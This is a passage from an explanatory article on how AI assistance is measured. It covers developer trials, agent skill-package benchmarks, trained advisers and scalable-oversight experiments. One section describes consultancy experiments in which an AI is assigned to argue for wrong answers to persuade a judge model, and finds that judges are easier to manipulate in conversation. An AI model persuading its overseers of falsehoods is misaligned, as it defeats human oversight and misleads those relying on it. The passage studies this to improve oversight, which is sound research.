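METR then repeated its experiment with newer AI. Dubach reports that the new trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and is changing the design. More and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and Dubach reports that 30% to 50% of developers said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not give reliable times for each task.

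Developers can hide a large uplift by holding back from a trial the tasks on which AI helps. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer holds back 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes the remaining 10 and the 50 on which AI saves no time, and the measured average saving falls to about 7%.

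This kind of selection gets worse as the help improves, because people are least willing to give up the help they value most. A better AI could even produce a smaller measured uplift. This can happen at any skill level, so researchers could easily conclude by mistake that experts have nothing to gain.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the experiment to estimate how much the mix of tasks and people could matter. Its estimates of the speedup range from 5% to 25%, although some of its assumptions were chosen to favour large speedups.

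### Comparing people by education

Workers in one job have usually passed the same hiring process, so the gap between the strongest and the weakest is narrower than in the general population. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) avoided this narrow range in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, studied a short report and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

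The researchers report the results in standard deviations of the less educated group's unaided scores.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Uplift | 1.24 | 0.83 | |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. It helped the more educated less because they could already do more of what the assistant did. A ceiling effect may have contributed a little, since 21% of the more educated participants with AI scored close to full marks, compared with 13% of the less educated, but most people in both groups still had room to improve. The more educated were also slightly more likely to use the assistant (86% compared with 81%), so uptake doesn't explain their smaller gain.

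Many participants contributed little themselves. Of those who used the assistant, 64% copied its full text into the reply they submitted. Cruces and colleagues found that, among people who had asked for help with most parts of the task, those who spent little time on it scored as well as those who spent longer. When everyone then had to explain the cause of the problem and answer a few questions without AI, the faster group scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower.

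The results of people who delegated the task reflected the quality of the assistant far more than their own ability. A tester can therefore use these results to judge the assistant, but an employer would learn little from them about what staff have understood. The comparison is only exploratory, because participants chose how long to spend and how much help to ask for.

### When stronger participants gain more

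Cruces and colleagues list several other experiments in which weaker performers gained most. In one, with 758 management consultants, AI improved the work of the lower-performing half by about 43% and that of the top half by 17%. They also list exceptions.

In a field experiment, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI that offered business advice. On average, it had no significant effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the experiment gained, while those that had been doing badly lost. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that the advice made no difference to either group.

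Unlike a suggested reply to a customer, business advice requires the owner to decide which of several ideas suits the business, and then find the money and time to carry it out. People who already run a business well are probably better at both. Profit also has no maximum, so being ahead at the start did not limit how much they could gain. The result fits the earlier model in which weak recipients fail to use good advice, except that the model assumed bad advice did no harm, while the weaker owners here would have been better off without the AI.

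In a university debating competition, too, more capable participants gained more from AI. The AI can't do the whole task, because a debater has to pick the strongest argument from its suggestions and then defend it against an opponent.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experienced or inexperienced programmers more. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found larger gains among the less experienced, but a study of more than 160,000 developers found gains mostly among the experienced. The larger study did not assign the AI at random, so experienced developers may simply have been better at choosing when to use it.

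The rule that experts gain least is reasonable when the AI supplies a nearly finished answer that experts could have written themselves, such as a support reply or business email. It is unreliable when recipients need skill to choose among suggestions or carry them out. In that case, people with middling or high skill may gain most, and beginners may gain nothing or even do worse.

### From experts to novices

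Testing the American software company's AI only on its best agents would have shown no productivity gain, even though the same AI helped the weakest agents solve 36% more problems. Of the possible explanations for a null result among experts, only bad advice is a reason to expect the same result among novices. Even then, novices may do worse because they are less able to spot the mistakes.

Researchers who want to know what novices can do with an AI therefore need to recruit novices. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. About 5% of participants with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference.

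Choosing novices avoided a ceiling effect but brought the trial close to a floor effect, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed. The trial was also too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the full completion rate from 7% to 14%. By the formula for comparing two success rates, that would take about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. The result is good evidence that AI from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete the whole set, but weak evidence about the quality of the advice. The trial also did not measure how much the same advice would help people with some training, who might be able to carry it out.

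## Language models as recipients of instructions and advice

Language models are convenient recipients for testing assistance because they normally start each run with no memory of the last one. A tester can give a model the same task twice, once with help and once without, and neither attempt affects the other. By contrast, the support agents whose AI went down still worked better than they had before it arrived, so nobody could measure their old baseline again.

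Most of these experiments test skill packages. An agent is a language model together with a *framework*, the software that gives the model its files and tools and carries out its commands. The tester runs the same agent on two copies of a task, one with the package and one without, and scores both results the same way. The difference between the two scores is the package's uplift for that agent.

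### The same agent with and without a package

*SkillsBench* applies this design to 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and framework, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The instructions never mention the packages, so the agent has to find the right one and open it. Automatic checks reject any package that gives away the answer to a particular task, because the benchmark would otherwise measure only whether the agent can copy.

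The packages raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The uplift ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. The benchmark also reports the *normalised gain*, which is the uplift divided by the headroom (the gap between the original pass rate and 100%). GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands framework rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, or 15.8 points out of a possible 48.5, for a normalised gain of 33%. Dividing the uplift by 1 − s in the either-partner model makes the same correction.

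How much room an agent had to improve does not seem to explain how much it gained. In the published scores, baseline and uplift have a correlation of only about −0.03. The six agents with the lowest baselines gained 17 points on average, the middle six gained 19 and the top six gained 13. The agent with the lowest baseline (16%) gained least. Even the best agent failed nearly half the tasks when working alone, so none was near a ceiling.

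The framework also seems to affect how much the packages help. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43% of tasks in Claude Code and 42% in OpenHands without the packages, which added 18 points in Claude Code and 11 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in its own company's framework than in OpenHands. The packages were the same and the room for improvement was nearly the same, so the likely reason is that the models made better use of the packages in their own companies' frameworks.

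The average uplift of 16.6 points is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary mix of work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the packages made no measurable difference. This is a sensible way to build a test that compares packages, since it removes tasks that are too easy or too hard to show a difference, but it also removes much of the work for which packages are useless.

### Tasks the agent already passes

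A developer choosing among hundreds of thousands of public packages will rarely find a benchmark that covers the one they need. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces SkillAudit, a system that reads a package and writes three tasks for it. An agent tries each task once with the package and once without, and a language model marks both attempts against the same checklist. The researchers used SkillAudit to test 226 popular packages covering 23 kinds of occupation.

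Claude Sonnet 4 passed every checklist item without help in 23.9% of the tasks, and Sonnet 4.6, in the same framework, did so in 50.3%. No package, however good, could show a gain on those tasks. These shares are surprisingly high for a system that is supposed to write tasks targeting what the agent can't already do. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones would presumably pass even more of the tasks alone.

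| Framework and model | Baseline (%) | Uplift (points) | Uplift as a share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 24.8 | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 18.3 | 77% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 20.7 | 59% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 16.4 | 82% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 18.5 | 66% |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.4 | 13.0 | 63% |

Here the uplift does fall as the baseline rises, with a correlation of −0.90. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows no such decline. In both Codex and Claude Code, the newer model gained a larger share of the points available to it.

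Tasks at the ceiling can't contribute a gain, so the average uplift on the remaining tasks must be at least 27 points for Sonnet 4 (20.7 divided by 0.761) and 33 for Sonnet 4.6 (16.4 divided by 0.497). The newer model apparently gained more from the packages on tasks where it had room to improve, even though its average uplift across all tasks was about a fifth lower. The tasks with room to improve were not the same for both models.

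For GPT-5.4 in Codex, the researchers also grouped the tasks by how well the agent did alone. The packages added 65 points on tasks where it had passed fewer than half the checklist items, 27 points on the middle group, and 3 points where it had passed more than 80%. That last group held 60% of the tasks. Part of the pattern is probably regression to the mean, as in the Alibaba trial, because the agent tried each task only once without the package. Researchers could avoid this by using one unaided attempt to group the tasks and another as the baseline for measuring the uplift.

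Differences between occupations are just as hard to interpret. With the packages, GPT-5.4 passed 91% of checklist items on teaching tasks and 96% on cleaning and grounds maintenance. Without them, it passed 52% and 91%, so the uplifts were 40 points and 5 points. The larger uplift on teaching could mean that the teaching packages are better or that GPT-5.4 knows less of what they contain.

### Completing a task and following the package

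An agent can score near the maximum on one measure and far below it on another. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested about 500 packages on roughly 1,000 tasks. It gave each attempt one score for whether the agent produced what the user had asked for and another for whether it worked in the way the package prescribed. For example, one package prescribes a website's new command, "hf", where an agent without the package uses the older "huggingface-cli".

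| Score out of 100 | Task completed, alone | Task completed, with package | Package's method followed, alone | Package's method followed, with package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 85.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 45.7 | 50.0 | 18.6 | 25.2 |

Judged by completed tasks, the packages did little for Opus 4.8. But they changed how it worked a great deal.

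Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 had almost the same baselines on both scores. With the packages, Sonnet's score for following the method rose by 37 points and Kimi's by 11. Both models had about the same room to improve, and the researchers told every agent that the packages were available, so Kimi seems to have made less use of the same instructions.

Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest of the 19 agents tested, had the smallest average gain across the two scores (5.5 points). Sonnet 4.6 had the largest (22.1), and the stronger Opus 4.8 gained 16.2. This roughly fits the earlier model in which the effect of advice is largest for recipients of intermediate ability.

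The score for following the method measures uptake rather than advice quality, since an agent that followed a bad package would also score well. The marking scheme came from the packages, so some improvement was almost inevitable, as Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge. They also work at Tessl, which runs a registry of packages and so has an interest in finding that packages matter. The score is still useful for strong agents, because a tester can use it to check whether an agent that succeeded with a package made any use of it.

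### One set of packages, many recipients

*FinSkillBench* shows how much a verdict on the same packages can depend on the agent. Nine models tried investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or estimating how it would fare in a market crash, with at most 12 turns for each task. The researchers then repeated the comparison with eight models in a second framework, Hermes Agent. These are the results for the six models that appeared in both and produced usable answers:

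| Score out of 100 | Alone | With packages | Uplift | Alone, second framework | With packages, second framework | Uplift, second framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 28.5 | 69.9 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 67.8 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.8 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 37.1 | 68.6 | 31.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 30.4 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
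| GPT-5.4 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 9.1 | 40.8 | 66.0 | 25.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 28.5 | 1.1 | 39.7 | 77.9 | 38.3 |

Phi-4, another model in the first framework, scored zero with and without the packages. This was a floor effect, as it used up its 12 turns on almost every task without finishing. Grok-4 often submitted answers in the wrong format and scored 10 alone and 8 with the packages. Neither model's results are much evidence about what the packages contained.

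GPT-5.4 gained little in the first framework even though it had 57 points left to gain, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result. With the packages, it finished more than 20 points behind GPT-4.1, an older model. The researchers suggest that uplift also depends on how reliably a model calls tools and follows instructions. Results from the second framework support this explanation. GPT-5.4 started from nearly the same baseline but gained 25 points instead of 9, and GLM-5.1 gained 38 instead of 1. One possible reason is that Hermes Agent presented the packages' programs as functions the model could call directly, whereas in the first framework the model had to run them as files.

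Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained far more in the second framework, 49.0 points instead of 12.5. Its score with the packages was 14 points higher there, but its unaided score was 23 points lower. So the lower unaided score accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the two gains. The unaided runs in the second framework also covered fewer tasks, in different proportions, which may explain some of the drop.

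The packages contained programs as well as written instructions, so the uplift reflects more than the effect of advice. To choose the best mix of 30 shares, for example, the agent needs a table of 900 numbers describing how their prices move together. Models tend to make small errors when copying that many numbers, and the errors change the answer. The packages supplied a tested program that received the numbers directly, and the average score on the simplest version of the task rose from 25 to 72.

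Agents without the packages had neither the program nor the written procedure, so for some tasks the experiment may be closer to giving a child a calculator than to teaching the child multiplication. Separating the effect of the programs from that of the text would take two more groups, one with only the text and one with only the programs. The researchers leave this to future work.

The researchers also asked the agents to write their own packages before starting each task, which raised the average score by only half a point. Substitution would explain this, because a model's own notes mostly contain what it already knows. In *SkillsBench*, self-written packages lowered three agents' scores by 8 to 12 points compared with no package, while packages by human experts raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. These agents' results clearly distinguished the two kinds of help, but text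 quality was not the only cause. Writing the packages also took effort away from the task, and the agents sometimes failed to find what they had written.

### When stronger models gain more

In *SkillForgeBench*, stronger models appear to gain more from help. Each of its 842 tasks has a checklist of typically about eight requirements. Loose scoring gives the share of requirements the agent met, while strict scoring counts attempts that met all of them.

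| Percentage | Loose, alone | Loose, with package | Strict, alone | Strict, with package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8 | 85.7 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 6.8 | 12.6 |

The packages added almost the same amount for both models under loose scoring (5.9 and 5.7 points). Under strict scoring, they added 19.2 points for Opus and 5.8 for Haiku. Across all eight models tested, the strict gain correlated closely with the baseline score. The researchers conclude that instructions can't replace a model's own ability, because following them completely requires ability.

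The strict scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear, though it may be correct. The packages multiplied both models' strict scores by about 1.9, and the same factor adds more points to a score of 20% than to a score of 7%. Across all eight models, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 and was largest for the model with the lowest baseline.

All-or-nothing marking can produce this pattern even if every model benefits equally on each requirement. Suppose a task has eight requirements, and an agent meets each one independently with a probability equal to its loose score. Its chance of meeting all eight is that probability raised to the eighth power. Opus would go from 16% to 29%, a gain of 13 points, and Haiku from 3% to 6%. Real requirements are not independent, so these scores are lower than the actual ones, but they reproduce most of the contrast between the models.

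The strict baselines were all between 5% and 22%. In this lower part of the logistic curve, the same advice adds more percentage points as ability rises. In log-odds, the packages added 0.92 for Opus and 0.69 for Haiku. Opus may well have benefited more, but the difference is much smaller on this scale than in percentage points, where the gains were 19.2 and 5.8.

There is better evidence that some packages suit strong models better than weak ones. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models published packages that had helped a strong model from the same family. In six of eight combinations of weak model and test, the weak model did worse with the package than without it. On spreadsheet tasks, for example, a package raised GPT-5.4's score from 59% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 48% to 39.5%. On data analysis, Qwen3.5-2B's score fell from 19% to 7%.

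Some of these drops could be chance, since one of the tests had only 70 questions, but Qwen's drop of 12 points on 150 questions is hard to attribute to chance. In SkillAudit, packages also lowered the score on 10.9% of tasks for Sonnet 4 and 3.8% for Sonnet 4.6, although with single attempts some of those losses would also be chance.

Lan and colleagues compared the steps that strong and weak models took on the same tasks. The packages left out steps that the strong model tended to take without being told, such as reopening a finished spreadsheet to check the edited cells. One weak model stopped as soon as the file had recalculated without errors. The researchers then had an AI rewrite the packages to include the missing steps. GPT-4.1 mini's score on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 25.5% with the original package to 48.5% with the rewritten one.

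The rewritten packages also helped GPT-5.4, although they were written for weaker models. Its score rose from 67.5% with the original package to 76.5% or 81.3%, depending on which weak model the rewrite was for. Anyone who had tested the original only on GPT-5.4 would have seen an 8.5-point gain and probably thought the package was sound. GPT-5.4 was filling most of the package's gaps, though evidently not every time, and the gaps became apparent only when weaker models failed.

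### Rules that exist only in the package

A package should still help strong models if it contains information they could not have learned elsewhere. Brett's telecommunications benchmark has nine tasks that depend on a company's own rules, such as counting a fault as 10 for a Platinum customer and 4 for a Silver one. Like the stories that judges in the debate experiments had not read, these rules are information the recipient does not already have.

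GLM-5 Turbo, the model with the highest baseline and the smallest average gain, passed three more of these tasks with the package. That would be little evidence by itself, but all the main models gained three or four. Together, MiniMax M2.5, Seed 2.0 Lite, GLM-5 Turbo and two versions of Nemotron had 20 passes out of 45 without the package and 37 with it.

According to the breakdown by difficulty, the packages gave GLM-5 Turbo a large benefit on the nine harder tasks but did not change its pass rates on the 28 easier ones, so the average gain was small. (The overall totals imply one fewer extra pass than the breakdown does.)

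The nine tasks tested private knowledge imperfectly. Brett designed them so that capable models would fail without the package, but the models passed three to five of them without it. Brett also refined the packages using results from the same benchmark, so they may work better on these tasks than on new ones.

### Small models that advise larger ones

Unlike a package, which offers the same text for every task of a type, an adviser that is itself a model can tailor its advice to each case. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to advise larger commercial models that they could not retrain. The adviser reads the case and writes its advice, the recipient produces an answer, and the adviser learns from the answer's score. To save money, the researchers trained each adviser with a cheap recipient, then tested it with a stronger one that was not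 used in training.

| Task and recipient | Alone | With the trained adviser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-4o mini (similarity score) | 33.1 | 45.8 | +12.7 |
| Translation, GPT-5 (similarity score) | 46.2 | 47.8 | +1.6 |
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini (% correct) | 64.8 | 76.8 | +12.0 |
| Tax, GPT-5.2 (% correct) | 67.2 | 85.6 | +18.4 |
| Software, Gemini 2.5 Flash (average steps) | 19.1 | 14.4 | −4.7 |
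| Software, Gemini 3 Pro (average steps) | 31.7 | 26.3 | −5.4 |

The translations were from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. The score measures how closely a translation resembles the correct one, and a human expert scored 51.6. GPT-5 was already near that level without help, and Asawa and colleagues attribute its small gain partly to its limited room to improve.

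Substitution, where the recipient's own ability takes the place of advice, may be just as important. With the adviser's help, GPT-4o mini reached almost the same score as GPT-5 alone, so the adviser may have learned little that GPT-5 could not already work out. Testing the adviser only on GPT-5 would have made it look nearly useless.

In the experiment on tax returns, the recipient attempted a return, the adviser commented on it, and the recipient then revised it. The stronger recipient, GPT-5.2, gained more than the other model. The two started from almost the same score, so a difference in headroom can't explain this. GPT-5.2 may have been better at acting on good comments or ignoring bad ones. But the test set contained only 25 returns, and the 6.4-point difference between the gains is equivalent to fewer than two of them.

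The tax experiment also included an adviser that the researchers had not trained, and its comments lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 52.0%. Replacing it with the trained adviser raised the score by nearly 25 points, twice the trained adviser's improvement over no advice. Because GPT-4.1 mini followed bad comments, its scores showed more of the difference between the two advisers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61.2% of the software problems both with and without the trained adviser, but it took about a quarter fewer steps with the adviser. The adviser had learned, for example, to recommend searching the files for relevant text instead of listing the contents of folders. Gemini 3 Pro also took fewer steps with the adviser and solved about as many problems as it did without it.

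Counting steps alone would also have been misleading. The untrained adviser cut Flash's average to 13.7 steps, slightly fewer than with the trained one, but the share of problems solved fell to 52.6%. Asawa and colleagues' training reward counted both steps and problems solved.

### Where training loses its signal

A recipient that hides the quality of advice also makes an adviser hard to train. Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the adviser writes several pieces of advice for the same case and becomes more likely to write advice like the pieces that scored above average. If the recipient acts the same whatever the advice, every piece gets the same score, so none is above average and the adviser learns nothing from that case.

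The earlier example, in which good advice adds 1.0 log-odds and poor advice adds 0.2, gives a rough idea of how hard it is for the adviser to learn from outcomes. Suppose the recipient has a 50% baseline and tries a case once with each piece of advice. It succeeds with the good advice and fails with the poor advice 33% of the time, so the adviser learns the right lesson. The opposite happens by chance 15% of the time, and the rest are ties.

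When the baseline is 95%, those figures fall to 4% and 2%, and about 94% of comparisons are ties. The adviser gets the right lesson about one-eighth as often, although each attempt takes as many resources to run.

Cases that the recipient always fails are equally uninformative, so for the software experiment Asawa and colleagues removed the training problems that were too hard for the cheap recipient, leaving 56 of 100. The problems it could always solve were still useful because the reward also depended on the number of steps, which good advice could reduce.

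A more direct rule would keep only the cases in which the recipient's action depends on the advice. A trainer could look for these by giving the recipient contrasting advice on the same case and comparing what it does. The trainer would have to repeat each comparison several times, because a model can act differently even when given the same case and advice twice.

Choosing cases this way ties the training to one recipient. GPT-4o mini may need good advice to correctly translate a sentence that GPT-5 translates correctly with any advice or none. The adviser's average uplift on the chosen cases would also overstate its value in ordinary use, for the same reason as in *SkillsBench*, where reviewers removed the tasks on which packages made no difference.

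## Experiments that assign good and bad advice

Giving one recipient contrasting advice on the same case is useful for measurement as well as training. Suppose a tester rigs a calculator to show the right answer to a random half of the sums and a wrong answer to the rest. Each person's results then give P⁺, the success rate with right advice, and P⁻, the success rate with wrong advice. A tester who also knows how well each person does alone can find both rates at every level of ability.

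Assigning good and bad advice at random removes the link between the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the question. Researchers can instead split results by whether a real assistant happened to be right, but its mistakes tend to fall on questions that people also find harder.

### Telling an AI which answer to defend

In open consultancy, the AI picks its own side, so blind trust works well if the AI is usually right. In *assigned-side consultancy*, the researcher makes the AI defend the wrong answer half the time.

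In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems. The model chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would have scored over 90% without providing any oversight.

Assigning sides avoids this problem but makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that if debate beats assigned-side consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

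Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much a method rewards an AI for telling the truth. Suppose that training rewards the AI with the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to whichever answer the AI defended. Let T be the judge's probability for the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and F the judge's probability for the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The AI earns log T for defending the truth and log F for defending the falsehood, so

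agent score difference = log T − log F

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Because this is positive, the AI does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero.

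Three invented judges show how the measures disagree. The open consultant in this example picks the true answer 90% of the time.

| Judge | T | F | Average probability for the truth, open | Average probability for the truth, assigned | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Undecided at first, weighs the arguments | 90% | 40% | 87% | 75% | 0.81 |
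| Already 95% sure of the truth, ignores the AI | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 2.94 |

In open consultancy, the judge who believes everything does slightly better than the one who weighs the arguments. The agent score difference ranks these two correctly, but it gives the highest score to the judge who ignores the AI. That score is log(0.95) − log(0.05), or about 2.94. It depends only on what the judge already knew, so it would be the same for any AI and any method of consultation.

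The remedy is to calculate the score the judge would have earned with no AI, which is the log-odds the judge gave the truth before the consultation. This score is 2.94 for the judge who ignores the AI and 0 for the undecided judge, so the consultation added nothing for the first judge and 0.81 for the second.

### A small test of the measure

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 defended the answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The Claude models sometimes had a calculator.

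Logarithms become infinite if a judge gives an answer zero probability, so the researchers used squared errors instead. Their formula then simplifies to 2(T − F), which converts directly into the average probability the judge assigned to the true answer when the AI defended each side equally often.

| Method | Published score | Average probability for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
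| One written argument | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate performed best, but it added only 3 to 5 points to the judge's unaided score. The judge had at most 19 points to gain, so the test could not have shown a large benefit from any method.

Judges did far worse with consultancy than with no help. The researchers conclude that a judge who converses with the AI is easier to manipulate than one who reads a single argument. That may be true, but the instructions also differed. The researchers told the consultant that its "sole goal" was to convince the judge, but gave the AI writing a single argument the same instructions as a debater.

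The single argument left the judge's score almost unchanged. The judge may have ignored the argument, or it may have gained about as much from true arguments as it lost from false ones. The agent score difference cannot distinguish these cases. Measuring how much the judge's answers depend on the advice requires the probabilities behind the score. P⁺ here is T and P⁻ is 1 − F, so P⁺ − P⁻ is T + F − 1. That is 100 points for the invented judge who believes everything, 30 points for the one who weighs the arguments, and zero for the one who ignores the AI.

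### The same advice at different levels of ability

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve openly available language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The problems covered eight areas, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, genetics and quantum mechanics. The researchers chose each suggested answer, so they knew whether it was right.

The main analysis of ability used nine models and arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem 48 times without advice. Half of these attempts were used to select problems that the model solved only some of the time, and the other half to measure its ability. Keeping the halves separate prevents the regression to the mean that probably distorted the Alibaba trial.

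In this analysis, a "strong recipient" is a model working on a problem it usually solves, and a "weak recipient" may be the same model working on a harder one. The researchers showed the model a wrong number close to the right answer. On problems the models almost never solved alone, this raised the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they usually solved, the same kind of suggestion cut the success rate from 76% to 22% in one case and from 100% to 41% in another.

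One likely reason a wrong answer can help is that showing a model a number also made neighbouring numbers more probable, often including the right one. This moved models that didn't have the answer closer to it, but it could only move models that already had the answer away from it.

Eight of the nine models each had a single threshold of ability above which a near miss did more harm than good. This threshold ranged from a 16% to a 47% chance of solving the problem alone. A tester who used only problems that a model found very hard might therefore have recorded a gain from an adviser that was never right.

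The earlier formula for the success rate with an adviser who is right a fraction r of the time, rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻, turns these results into a rule about when advice is worth having. Setting it equal to the solo success rate s gives the accuracy at which the advice breaks even:

break-even accuracy = (s − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

Suppose a weak recipient succeeds 20% of the time alone, 80% with right advice and 10% with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy is 0.10/0.70, or 14%. Now suppose a strong recipient succeeds 90% of the time alone, 98% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy is then 0.40/0.48, or 83%. An adviser who is right 60% of the time would raise the weak recipient's success rate from 20% to 52% and lower the strong recipient's from 90% to 79%.

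The strong recipient in this example follows bad advice too often to hide it. If an always-wrong adviser replaced an always-right one, the recipient's success rate would drop by 48 points. Similarly, the models that Kawada and Kellis tested often neither rejected nor repaired bad advice.

Being able to spot a mistake also did not guarantee that a model would avoid it. In the logic puzzles, the researchers showed models solutions that broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected all of these solutions when asked to check them, but adopted all of them when asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions offered as suggestions. Each of the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions it had rejected.

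More deliberation might change this. On the science problems, the models could write thousands of words of working, but ten of the twelve typically wrote a couple of dozen at most. Gemma-4-31B, one of the exceptions, adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when it deliberated least and 21% when it deliberated most. The leading models of late 2026 routinely reason at length, so they may resist bad advice better than the models in this experiment did.

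### Mistakes the recipient would have made anyway

Two advisers who are wrong equally often can do very different amounts of damage, because people are less likely to notice an error that matches their own. In the earlier sum, 4 × 28 + 15, a child who carries 4 instead of 3 while multiplying will get 137. If the calculator also shows 137, it will seem to confirm the child's answer, whereas 151 might prompt the child to try again.

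Kawada and Kellis tested this by finding each model's most common wrong answer to a problem. They compared it with wrong answers that the model had not produced, but that were about as far from the correct answer and had the same relation to its last digit. All nine models accepted their own most common wrong answers more often than the others.

| Wrong answers accepted | The model's own typical mistake | A comparable mistake |
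|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 65% | 6% |
| The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models | 99% | 63% to 66% |

Gemma-4-31B was the best at rejecting wrong answers in general, but it also had the largest gap between how often it accepted its own typical mistakes and how often it accepted unfamiliar ones. Two advisers that each gave it 20 wrong answers in every 100 would be equal by the usual measure of advice quality, but Gemma would accept about 13 wrong answers from an adviser that made Gemma's typical mistakes and about one from an adviser that made unfamiliar ones.

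These mistakes are dangerous because the recipient is already inclined to make them. On most of the problems in the comparison, the model gave its typical mistake a higher probability than the correct answer before it saw any suggestion. An adviser trained on similar data might well share the recipient's mistakes, so its second opinion is worth less than its accuracy implies.

Changing the wording of a suggestion from "my calculator showed" to "I believe the answer is" made all nine models less likely to accept the same wrong number, typically by about 18 points. Researchers comparing two advisers therefore have to introduce them in the same way.

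### Showing advice only when it should help

If break-even accuracy varies by recipient and problem, withholding some advice may be better. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers. Each worker read descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm had also estimated this risk for every defendant.

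Participants always gave an estimate before seeing any advice. The algorithm was the same in every group, but the researchers varied when participants saw its estimate. One group saw it every time, and another saw it in a random selection of cases. For a third group, a separate program compared the person's estimate with the algorithm's and showed the advice if it predicted the algorithm's estimate was closer to the actual outcome. For a fourth, the researchers used the known outcome to show the advice only when it was closer.

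The scores below are 100 × (1 − squared error). A participant who put a defendant's risk at 30% would score 91 if the defendant went on to comply and 51 if not.

| When participants saw the advice | Score | Uplift | Advice copied exactly, when shown and different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71.9 | | |
| At random | 75.5 | 3.6 | 68% |
| Always | 77.0 | 5.1 | 31% |
| When the program predicted it would help | 78.1 | 6.2 | 74% |
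| When it really was closer | 82.5 | 10.6 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 80 in every group, but the uplift in the last row is almost three times the uplift from showing its advice at random. Part of the difference comes from how the advice was selected. In the last group, seeing any advice was a sign that the participant's own estimate was the worse of the two, which is information the algorithm did not have. Even so, the results clearly show uplift changing while the adviser stayed the same.

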